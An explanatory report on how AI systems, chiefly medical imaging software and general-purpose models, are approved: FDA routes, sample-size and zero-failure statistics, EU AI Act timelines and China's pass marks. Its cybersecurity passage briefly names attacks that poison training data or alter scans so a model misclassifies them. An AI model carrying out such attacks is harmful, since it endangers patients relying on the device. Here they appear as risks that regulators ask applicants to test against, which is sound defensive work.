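# Evidence standards and pre-submission review in the approval of AI systems

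## Who approves AI systems, and how an approval proceeds

Before a company may sell or deploy certain AI systems, someone outside the team that built them must agree that they are safe enough. For software that reads medical scans, a government agency decides in the United States and a private certifier decides in the European Union. State agencies decide for driverless taxis in California. For a large language model, the company itself often makes the final decision. In each case, the applicant gives the reviewer a submission, which contains documents, test results and an argument that the results are good enough. The reviewer compares it with an evidence standard, a rule (sometimes unwritten) for what the applicant must show, how strongly, and by what kind of test.

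Most of this is modeled on approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm run tests before some further step, typically selling the product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step. The regulator needs the power both to require tests and to veto that step. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, made developers of the largest models report certain test results but gave officials no power to stop a release. Officials who had a veto but could not require tests would have to guess whether to use it. A regulator with both powers can also dictate how the firm tests, because the firm cannot sell without data that the regulator will accept.

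Approval regulation puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If the evidence is ambiguous, the product stays off the market, and nobody has to show that it is dangerous. Under rules that apply after harm occurs, the product goes on sale first, and an injured person or an enforcement agency has to prove that something was wrong with it. Most regulated industries are subject to both kinds of rules. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and medical devices in the United States, also inspects factories, collects injury reports and can remove a product that it has already allowed on the market.

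### Why regulators ask for proof in advance, and what it costs

The usual justification is that the applicant knows more than the reviewer. A company knows which scans it left out of the test set and how many earlier versions failed, while the reviewer knows little beyond what the submission contains. In the formal models that Carpenter and Ezell draw on, the firm starts with a better estimate of its product's quality than the regulator has, and experiments that both can observe narrow the gap. Because the regulator's standard is probably higher than the firm's own, the firm tests more than it otherwise would. A firm with more products on the way also has reason to protect its reputation with the agency, since a good one makes later approvals faster and more likely. The models assume that both sides can observe the experiments, but even in drug trials a sponsor may hold records that the regulator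 never sees.

The timing of studies also matters, because a firm has less reason to finish them once it is selling its product. Five years after the FDA approved its new drugs of 2008, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies, according to a count that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology software, asked the US FDA to exempt four types of radiology AI from review before sale under certain conditions, so that a manufacturer with an earlier clearance could release later products of the same type without a new one. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency's main reason was that reviewers learn little from clearing one device about whether its maker would develop the next one well. The FDA had looked back over several years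 of devices cleared under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put every one of those applications on hold before clearing it, each time partly because of the performance testing, and many came from manufacturers with an earlier authorisation. This is the agency's own account of a single code that it chose, and a hold means that the evidence was insufficient, not necessarily that the device was unsafe. Still, it counts heavily against the idea that experienced firms can be relied on to assess their own new products without FDA review.

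The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would notice a faulty product. On a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Such harm leaves little evidence for regulators to act on afterwards. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists the limits of monitoring after sale among the FDA's reasons for denying the exemption.

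Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the expense of review to the experiments that come before the decision, and little to the decision itself. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*, a count by the consultancy Innolitics, gives a median wait of 170.5 days for AI devices that took the ordinary US route for products resembling one already on sale. Two products of a new kind took 328 and 485 days. These figures cover only products that were authorized, so they leave out companies that gave up.

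The harm from keeping a good product from patients is harder to measure than the harm from approving a bad one. Harrison.ai, in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, argues that American patients are losing out because of a gap between the products available there and elsewhere, and says that people who commented on its petition broadly agreed that the gap is real. According to Carey, most of them still opposed the exemption. The company has an obvious interest, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. People injured by a bad product will complain to the regulator that approved it, while patients whom a delayed product would have helped rarely learn that it existed, so an agency that responds to complaints will tend towards caution. Nobody can put a firm number on the loss without knowing how well the delayed products work, which the review is meant to establish.

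Approval regulation also needs a clearly defined product. It developed around drugs, where each product is an identifiable molecule, the firms are known and few enough to track, and specialists have studied the likely harms, such as liver damage, for decades. Software with one stated medical use is fairly similar. Carpenter and Ezell argue that a general-purpose model fits badly because customers modify it, its uses are open-ended, and no one can list everything that might go wrong or estimate how likely each problem is. Some people have nevertheless proposed approval for such models, and *Certified Safe* (2024) collects several endorsements of licensing for the most advanced ones, including Senate testimony from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

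### Who decides

Six kinds of decision-maker appear in practice, and they differ most in whether they can say no.

A *regulator that authorises products* is a public agency whose consent the law requires before sale. The FDA is the standard example. It has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), and apparently none that uses generative AI. (American device law keeps the word "approval" for high-risk devices and calls the commonest decision "clearance"; the logic is the same.)

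A *notified body* is a private organisation that EU governments authorise to certify that products comply with EU law. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, is a notified body for medical devices, and the manufacturer pays its fees.

A *registration office* keeps a list that a service must join before launch. In China, providers of public-facing chatbots that could sway public opinion must file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, and submit a security assessment. Officials can decline to register a service.

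A *permit authority* licenses an activity in a particular place. The California Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing and for deploying driverless cars.

A *government tester without power to refuse* examines a system and reports what it finds, but the developer decides what to do next. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models in this way. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, complained in July 2026 that the AI Security Institute depends on companies' voluntary cooperation and has no link to regulatory action. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), similarly provides for voluntary government access to some models before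 release and states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

An *internal safety board* is part of the organisation that builds or deploys the system. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, its Safety Advisory Group reviews safety evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide.

| Who decides | Example | Does the law require approval? | Who runs the tests? |
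|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator that authorises products | FDA | Yes, for most moderate- and high-risk devices | The applicant |
| Notified body | TÜV SÜD | Yes, for products in higher-risk classes | The applicant; the body audits and may test |
| Registration office | Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for covered public services | The provider; officials may also test |
| Permit authority | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Yes | The applicant |
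| Government tester | UK AI Security Institute | No; the developer decides | The institute, with access from the developer |
| Internal safety board | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Usually not; company policy does | Company staff, sometimes with outsiders |

The last column shows that where the law requires approval, the applicant nearly always produces the evidence. The government tester does its own testing but has no power to refuse approval.

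### One product, four steps

Suppose a company has built software that reads CT scans of the head and moves suspected strokes to the top of the radiologist's list. AuntMinnie's *Harrison.ai wins U.S. FDA clearance for acute infarct triage* describes a real product of this kind, with a sensitivity (the share of real strokes that the software flags) of 89.2% on thin-slice scans and 85.7% on thick-slice ones. The hypothetical company first writes a statement of intended use, which sets out what the system does, for whom and where. In this case, the software prioritises scans of adults with suspected stroke in hospital emergency departments, and it does not diagnose. Everything afterwards refers back to this statement, so if the company later wants to claim that the software can rule out a stroke, it will need different evidence.

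Before applying, the company can ask the FDA for advice through the agency's Q-Submission Program, a step known as pre-submission review. It plans to test the software on 300 old scans from two hospitals, using the judgment of two radiologists to decide which scans show a stroke. FDA staff might answer that early strokes are easy to miss on a plain CT, so a later MRI would show more reliably whether the patient had a stroke. They might add that results from two hospitals with the same brand of scanner are weak evidence of how the software would perform in the rest of the country. Pre-submission review is generally optional, and a positive answer does not commit the agency to a favourable decision.

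After the company runs a larger study and files its submission, a screener does an acceptance check. The screener confirms that the submission includes the required intended use, software description, test report, cybersecurity documents and draft labelling, but does not assess the quality of the study. If the cybersecurity documents are missing, the screener returns the submission and substantive review does not begin.

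*Substantive review.* Specialists read the evidence. They may notice that nearly all the thick-slice scans came from one hospital, or that the report has no separate results for small strokes at the back of the brain. They then formally request the missing or better evidence in a deficiency letter, and the review clock usually stops until the company replies. A review cycle starts when the reviewers receive a submission or reply and ends when they issue their next letter or decision.

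The agency decides whether to approve the software for its stated intended use. In one case, FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency received a submission for a triage product from Harrison.ai on November 28, 2025 and cleared it on March 3, 2026, 95 days later. The decision covers the software as it stood at that time. A significant later change generally requires a new submission, unless the agency accepted a plan for that change in advance.

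Other decision-makers follow the same order more loosely. A company board may give advice, check the papers and decide in a single meeting.

### A complete submission, good evidence and a safe system

People who say that a system "passed review" can mean any of several things, and the stroke software shows how far apart they lie.

A submission is complete when it contains every required part, even if the evidence is weak. For example, a test report in which the software caught 18 of 20 strokes would pass the acceptance check, but it is poor evidence for the reported sensitivity of 90%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true sensitivity runs from roughly 68% to 99%. If the software had caught 450 of 500 strokes, the reported sensitivity would be the same, but the interval would be about 87% to 92%. Evidence quality also depends on where the cases come from, since results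 from 500 strokes at one hospital may not hold at another. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, objected to the Harrison.ai petition, arguing in part that developers have trained most medical imaging models only on past data and that trials which follow patients forward are still scarce.

Good evidence supports a claim about a system under test conditions, but safety depends on what happens in use. If the 90% figure is right, the software fails to flag ten strokes in every hundred, and whether those patients come to harm depends on how the hospital works. If radiologists still read every scan promptly, the software can only help. But if they learn to leave unflagged scans until the end of the shift, the patients it misses wait longer than they would have without it, and no test of the software alone would have revealed this. Carpenter and Ezell give a larger example from banking,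 where regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

A safe system can also be submitted with too little evidence. A reviewer who rejects it has judged the evidence correctly but has still kept a good product from patients. So a rise in the pass rate after a reform is hard to interpret by itself, because applicants may have built better systems, tested them better, or learned to complete the application better.

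### The European timetable

The EU's AI Act is the broadest attempt so far to make evidence a condition of deployment across many uses of AI, and its central duties do not apply yet. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, these include risk management, documentation and an assessment of conformity before sale. They were due to begin in August 2026, with a year longer for AI inside products that already have safety laws of their own. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, moved both dates:

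- December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement;
- August 2, 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws in Annex I, which include the law on medical devices.

The legislators' stated reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. Companies would have had to prove conformity before anyone had settled what counted as proof.

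Once the duties apply, only some systems will need outside approval. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently involve a notified body; for the others, providers assess their own systems. The stroke software falls under Annex I. It already needs a certificate under EU medical device law, and the AI Act will add to what the certifier must check.

Two transitional rules matter to anyone planning a submission. First, a company that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date may keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design (systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case). This gives companies a clear incentive to launch early, though a weaker one for software they keep revising. Second, notified bodies that already work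 under the product safety laws may, on certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That period ends in late January 2028, about six months before the duties for medical devices begin, so a manufacturer who files in the spring of 2028 will need a notified body designated under the AI Act itself.

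## Setting the standard for a system with a defined use

The statement of intended use largely determines what evidence an applicant must produce. For the hypothetical stroke software, the company must support nearly every phrase of that statement with evidence.

| Words in the statement | What the company has to show | What would fall short |
|---|---|---|
| "adults with suspected stroke" | Performance across everyone whom doctors suspect of stroke, including people who turn out to have something else | Obvious strokes mixed with scans of healthy volunteers |
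| "CT scans of the head" | Performance on each scanner type and slice thickness that the label allows | Scans from one brand of scanner |
| "hospital emergency departments" | Results from several hospitals, small ones among them | Results from one teaching hospital |
| "moves to the top of the list" | Doctors see flagged scans sooner, and the other patients do not wait dangerously long | A figure for sensitivity alone |
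| "does not diagnose" | A screen and label that keep doctors from treating a flag as a diagnosis | A disclaimer in the manual |

A narrower statement needs less evidence. If the company has few thick-slice scans, it can restrict the product to thin-slice ones and accept a smaller market. If it wants to tell doctors they can safely send a patient home, it must follow patients long enough to learn who had a stroke after all, and the product may no longer qualify for the same route to market.

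### What each American route requires

Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, named after a section of the device law. The applicant picks a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and shows that its own product is substantially equivalent. The predicate does not need to contain AI, but it must have the same intended use as the new product. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the applicant's data must show that the new product is as safe and effective as the predicate.

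Substantial equivalence is a comparison, so its strength as a standard depends on the predicate. If reviewers accepted a product slightly worse than its predicate, and then another slightly worse than that one, quality could decline even if each decision looked reasonable. Fixed requirements for a whole type of device limit this risk.

Those requirements often come from the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate. The applicant must show that general controls, such as the duty to report injuries, together with any special controls for that type of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA sets the special controls when it grants the request, and later companies can use the product as a predicate if they meet the same controls. For example, the FDA granted Viz.AI's De Novo request for stroke triage software in 2018,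 and competitors have since used the 510(k) route. The first applicant therefore has some influence over what its competitors must prove.

Special controls can take years to reach the published regulations. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two final orders for medical software, one covering programs that analyse images from a swallowed capsule camera. The special controls for that software address algorithm failure, false positives and electromagnetic interference. The FDA first applied the classification in December 2023, almost three years earlier. Anyone looking for the current standard should read the agency's individual De Novo decisions as well as the regulations.

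High-risk devices go through full premarket approval (PMA). The applicant must give reasonable assurance that its product is safe and effective, without relying on similarity to another product. This requires clinical evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service. Few AI devices have needed PMA so far, because the FDA has classified most of them as moderate-risk.

### The FDA's list of evidence for AI devices

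The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) gives the fullest list of what an AI applicant should provide on any of these routes. It was still a draft in October 2026. An earlier FDA agenda had put the final version on the B-list, for documents that the agency publishes if resources permit. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the final version is now among the top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

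Even the final version will not be binding. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and an applicant may satisfy the law in another way. But the agency based these recommendations on its experience reviewing AI devices, so an applicant who departs from them ought to be ready to explain why. Some legal references in the draft are out of date because new quality-system rules took effect in February 2026.

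The applicant describes the device's inputs, outputs and users, its place in clinical work, and how much it automates compared with current practice. If hospitals can adjust the alert threshold, the applicant explains who may do so and how a doctor can tell which setting is active. The applicant separately describes the model's architecture and training, any pre-trained model it builds on, and how the developers chose the threshold. The FDA wants enough detail for a competent AI practitioner to produce an equivalent model.

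**Data.** A model can score well for the wrong reason. If photographs of melanomas tend to include a ruler and photographs of harmless moles do not, a model may learn to recognise rulers. Testing it on more photographs from the same clinics will not expose the mistake, because they will show the same pattern. The FDA therefore says that test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the training data, and asks how the company kept the test set away from its developers. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A company that relies on data from patients abroad should explain how those patients and their medical care compare with those in the United States.

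Developers may remove poor scans from the training data, but they should process test data only as the finished product would. Hospitals will send blurred scans, so the test set needs them too unless the product itself rejects them.

The applicant must also defend its reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition. If this evidence relies on doctors' judgment, the FDA asks how many doctors took part, their qualifications, what information they saw, whether they worked independently and how much they disagreed. If the doctors often disagreed, any score is hard to interpret, because some of the software's apparent errors may actually be the doctors' errors.

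The company should fix its success criteria and analysis plan before testing the system's performance. It should justify the number of patients, report every estimate with a confidence interval, and break the results down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment. Public summaries of authorised devices have often lacked these breakdowns. If the company adjusts the model after seeing the test results, it has in effect trained on the test set. The FDA also asks which version of the model the company tested and how it differs from the one for sale.

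Testing the software alone may be enough when it operates with little human involvement. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is typically a reader study, in which doctors read scans with and without the software. The company should also check that users understand the output and its limits, for instance that a patient may still be having a stroke when the software flags nothing.

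For cybersecurity, the FDA asks for at least penetration testing and tests with malformed inputs. It also lists threats specific to AI, such as an attacker who corrupts the training data or alters a scan so that the model misclassifies it. A 2022 law requires the maker of a device that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, according to the Congressional Research Service.

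The FDA's requirements for monitoring a device's performance after sale depend on the route to market. For a 510(k), the most common route, the FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan unless a special control for that type of device requires one. It can create such a control when it grants a De Novo request, and it can make monitoring a condition of a PMA. The 510(k) route therefore has the weakest monitoring requirement, although the FDA warns that testing before sale may not fully control the risks because patients, equipment and patterns of disease change.

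### How many patients are enough

The FDA asks applicants to justify their sample size but sets no general minimum. Suppose that the stroke company wants to show that sensitivity exceeds 80%, a target that makers of triage software have often used, and believes that the true figure is 90%. It accepts a 2.5% chance of passing if the true figure is only 80%, and wants an 80% chance of passing if it is right. The usual approximation for the number of stroke patients is

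n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

where p₀ is 0.80, p₁ is 0.90, z₁ is 1.96 (for the 2.5% error) and z₂ is 0.84 (for the 80% power). The top line comes to 0.784 + 0.252 = 1.036. Dividing by 0.10 and squaring gives about 107.4, so the company needs 108 patients who really had a stroke. An exact calculation confirms that this is enough: the software passes if it flags at least 95 of the 108, and at a true sensitivity of 90% it will do so 81% of the time.

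The study's chance of success falls sharply if the company has overestimated the software's sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 85%, the software is still better than the target, but the same study will succeed only 24% of the time. A study designed for a sensitivity of 85% needs 471 stroke patients.

Finding those patients can be the harder part. If only 2% of the people scanned have a stroke, scanning 5,400 people will yield 108 positive cases on average. To be 90% sure of getting at least 108, the company should plan to scan roughly 6,100.

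Companies usually avoid this by collecting old scans from patients with confirmed strokes and adding a set of negative scans. This is a legitimate way to estimate sensitivity if the strokes are typical of those the software will meet, but it does not show how often a flag will be correct. Suppose the software flags 90% of patients who have a stroke and 10% of those who do not. In a test set that is half strokes, nine flags in ten are correct. Among 1,000 emergency patients of whom 20 have a stroke, the software flags 18 of the 20 and 98 of the others, so fewer than one flag in six is correct.

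Most studies include too few cases from each subgroup. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients will contribute about 11 of the 108 strokes. If the software detects 10 of the 11, the estimate is 91%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to nearly 100%. That result is compatible with detecting almost every stroke in the group and with missing two in five. To test this group as rigorously as the whole population, the company would need 108 strokes within the group, which would require a study of about 54,000 patients in total at 2% prevalence.

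The FDA asks for statistical proof for a subgroup only when the applicant makes a specific claim about it, and otherwise asks for "reasonable numbers". This is a sensible compromise as long as nobody reads the subgroup table as proof of equal performance. When subgroups are small, at least one is also likely to look poor by chance. If true sensitivity were exactly 90% in ten separate groups of 11 stroke patients, there would be a 61% chance that the software would detect eight or fewer of the strokes in at least one group. A poor subgroup result is therefore a reason to collect more cases from that group before deciding that the software fails there.

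### What zero failures can prove

Some failures are so serious that an applicant hopes to see none at all. Suppose that a test of n cases produces no failures, and call the unknown true failure rate p. If the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean cases, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean cases.

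The approximation is rough for very small tests: with ten cases the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. That error is harmless, because it makes the estimate more cautious. Other errors make the system look safer than it is:

- *Related cases.* Three hundred scans from 30 patients carry less information than scans from 300 patients. If half of the variation in failures lies between patients, the usual correction for clustering reduces the 300 scans to the equivalent of about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to more than 5%.
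- *Missed failures.* If the people checking the results notice only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.
- *Unrepresentative cases.* The bound applies to cases like those in the test. Clean results from large hospitals tell little about small ones, and results from cooperative users tell little about someone trying to make the system fail.
- *Repeated attempts.* A company that fixes each failure and reruns the same cases will eventually get a clean result whatever the true failure rate is.

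The rule also stops applying once a failure occurs. With one failure, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n, so a company that discards that failure as an anomaly cuts its apparent maximum risk by more than a third.

### Approving changes in advance

Developers can retrain a model after authorisation without a new submission if they specified the changes in a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews as part of the original submission. Congress authorised such plans in 2022, although the FDA had accepted some as early as 2020, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Covington.

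The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, unlike the general guidance on AI devices. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the final guidance covers 510(k), De Novo and PMA submissions and includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

In the three main parts of a plan, the applicant lists the changes, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. The stroke company might plan to retrain its model on scans from a new brand of scanner. It could promise to test the new version on at least 471 unseen strokes, to release it only if sensitivity is convincingly above 80%, and to check that performance on the older scanners has not fallen. If the new version fails the test, the company keeps selling the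 old one. The plan would not let the company claim that the software can rule out a stroke, because that is a new intended use.

Few companies have taken up the option. Patryk Dabek of Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues searched FDA databases for AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 and found predetermined change control plans for 43 of 794, or 5.4%. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 90% of those plans listed the modifications, 83% gave a protocol and 72% included an assessment of impact. The total is low partly because the FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans only in December 2024, when many of the 794 devices were already on the market. It is also hard to tell how complete the plans are, because public records may omit parts that the FDA saw.

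Dabek's team called the low uptake a missed opportunity and concluded that unidentified barriers remain. One plausible barrier is that, while trying to get the first version authorised, the company must also design a convincing test for a model it has not built yet. Many software changes are also minor enough to need no new submission, which reduces the number of submissions a plan could save.

### Matching the evidence to the risk

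The device guidance gives every applicant much the same list. In January 2025 the FDA also published a draft on AI that companies use to produce evidence about drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making for Drug and Biological Products*, which puts more emphasis on how much evidence a particular use deserves. Covington still described it as a draft in August 2026. The AI here is a tool for answering a question about a drug, and the company has to show that its output is credible for that purpose. The FDA proposes seven steps:

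1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use: what the model does, and what other evidence will bear on the answer.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Write a plan for establishing that the output is credible, with more demanding tests for higher risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
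6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

One of the FDA's examples is a trial of a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. The company wants to use a model to predict which participants have a low risk of the reaction, so that those participants can go home after a dose while the others stay under observation. If this decision is based on the model alone, the model has great influence and a mistake could kill someone, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks whether a factory has filled vials of an injected drug to the right level. Staff also measure a sample of vials before release, so the model has less influence and the company needs less evidence.

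In the last step, if the evidence is too weak, the company can test more thoroughly, change the model, add safeguards, or bring in other evidence so that less depends on the model. In the trial, for example, doctors could examine each participant before discharge. The model would be no more accurate, but its errors would be less likely to affect a patient. If none of this is enough, the company narrows the context of use or abandons it.

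The scheme's weak point is the third step, because the company makes the first assessment of its own model's influence and has an interest in rating it low. It can say that a doctor makes the final decision whether the doctor exercises careful, independent judgment or just clicks a button. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the assessment with it early, but this helps only if FDA staff ask how the people making the decisions will behave in practice.

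### What the EU AI Act adds

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must prepare a technical file before sale and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the file's contents, many of which would be familiar to an FDA applicant: the intended purpose, the design of the model, the origin and labelling of the data, test results, human oversight, cybersecurity and a plan for monitoring after sale. The provider can also describe planned changes. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not trigger a new assessment.

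The Act requires some things that the FDA's draft does not. Providers must explain what they designed the system to optimise and what trade-offs they made. They must cover foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, as well as risks to health and safety. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, which makes it easier to trace a weak test to them.

Annex IV is much vaguer about how strong the evidence must be. It has no counterpart to the FDA's three clinical sites or its advice on statistical power, and the Act itself requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The delayed technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The gap is bigger for some products than for others. The stroke company can check its software against later MRI scans, but a company selling software that ranks job applicants has no such reference standard, because nobody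 knows how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

The readers also differ. For the stroke company, a notified body reviews the file instead of FDA staff, and the company can combine the AI Act file with its existing one. But for most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system. Officials may then see the file only if they request it during the ten years the provider must keep it, so a provider that doesn't expect a request has less reason to make the file convincing.

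### When there is no single right answer

The stroke software either flags a scan or does not, but a chatbot that advises patients can give a different answer each time, and several may be acceptable. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper with 26 questions about how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI. On its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a statement of what evidence the agency expects.

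The FDA's discussion paper starts from risk, as the drug framework does. It places software on a grid according to how far the software directs or takes action and how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA places advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy low on the grid and advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain high, even though both only give information. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not lower the risk. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid corresponds to the existing device classes.

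The FDA then borrows from the way doctors are assessed. Examiners test a sample of a doctor's knowledge and judgment, since they can't test every possible case, and supervisors watch the doctor work. For a device, the first stage would be benchmarking, a large set of tests on the finished product. These would check, among other things, whether it recognises emergencies, stays within its intended use, admits uncertainty and answers consistently when the user rephrases a question. Excessive caution would also count as a failure, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to hospital.

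The second stage would confirm the results under clinical conditions. The FDA lists five methods, in order of rigour: running the software on past patient records, running it in a hospital with its outputs hidden from staff, trying it on actors playing patients, having clinicians judge its handling of real cases, and conducting a prospective study. Not every device would need a prospective study.

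When a question has no single correct answer, the company needs another standard of comparison. The FDA suggests the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or the performance of a median clinician in practice. These could lead to quite different decisions, because on a question that most doctors handle badly, a chatbot could beat the median doctor and still fall well short of an expert panel. The FDA would also consider letting a language model grade the answers, provided the grader is independent of both the device maker and the developer of the device's underlying model.

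The agency asks how applicants should choose endpoints and sample sizes. The rule of three shows why this is difficult. If 1,000 independent conversations contain no dangerous advice, the rate of dangerous advice is probably below 0.3%. At 100,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.3% would still mean 300 dangerous ones. If the graders catch only 70% of dangerous answers, the bound rises to about 0.43%. Running 100 questions ten times each does not produce 1,000 independent conversations. The bound also holds only if the test conversations resemble those that patients will have, which nobody can know with much confidence before launch.

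*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) raises a more basic objection. A company normally derives its pass mark from design requirements, but the FDA does not discuss how to write them for a product whose outputs vary and whose behaviour may keep changing. Without such requirements, a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of performance but no way to judge whether that performance is good enough.

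The most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain clearance, strongly favours this. A study before launch covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring can detect problems that nobody predicted, such as a supplier's change to the underlying model. That is a good reason to require monitoring, but a weaker one for reducing the initial tests. Patients who use the product before monitoring finds a fault suffer the consequences, and the FDA cited the limits of monitoring when it refused Harrison.ai's petition in April 2026. Lenz adds that the agency has offered similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them in practice. The case for the trade-off is stronger when mistakes are minor and quickly noticed than when a patient follows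 bad advice at home and nobody connects the outcome with the chatbot.

The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). Taylor lists draft guidance on generative AI among the FDA's top priorities for fiscal 2027. Some companies are not waiting for it. Innolitics says that UpDoc's software, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, is a language-model product that went through the 510(k) process. If so, it is an exception to the Congressional Research Service's finding that the agency had apparently authorised no generative AI device. By Innolitics' account, the software talks freely with patients but follows a fixed underlying protocol, supervised by a clinician. With such a design, much of the evidence can again concern a defined set of decisions, each with a right answer.

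## What governments ask for before a general-purpose model is released

A general-purpose model has no single intended use on which reviewers could base their evidence requirements, so governments have had to ask for something else. China sets numerical pass marks for a model's answers. The EU and California want developers to explain in writing how they assessed and reduced the risks. American and British officials test some models themselves, with the developers' agreement.

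| Where | What the developer provides | Who tests | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | An assessment report with required scores | The provider or an agency it hires; officials may also test | Yes, by declining to register the service |
| EU | A report on the model's risks and safeguards | The provider; the AI Office may run its own evaluations | There is no advance approval, but the Commission can request corrective measures |
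| California | A published safety framework and a report on each new model | The developer | No |
| United States (federal) | Access for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Government agencies | Not under the framework, though export controls have had that effect |
| United Kingdom | Access, if the developer agrees | The AI Security Institute | No |

### China's pass marks

Chatbot providers in China file a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration. According to SESEC, a European project on Chinese standardisation, the standard for this assessment first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from SAC/TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China built on it with a full national standard, GB/T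 45654-2025, formally titled *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. The main thresholds are the same in both documents.

Both versions list 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from promoting terrorism to harming the national image, so a model can fail for political speech as well as for dangerous instructions. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The last two, grossly inaccurate content and content that doesn't help the user, matter mainly for services like medical advice.

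| Part of the test | Minimum size | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that probe for risky content | Bank of 2,000; people check answers to 1,000, and software checks answers to 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500; sample of 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of 500; sample of 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |
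| Training data checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The provider builds the question banks itself. The main bank must contain at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the provider chooses the topics of the remaining 870. Under the 2025 standard, the bank must also cover every language and medium the service supports, and the provider must update it at least once a month. The 90% requirement applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes bad answers, so a service with good filters should do better in use than in the test.

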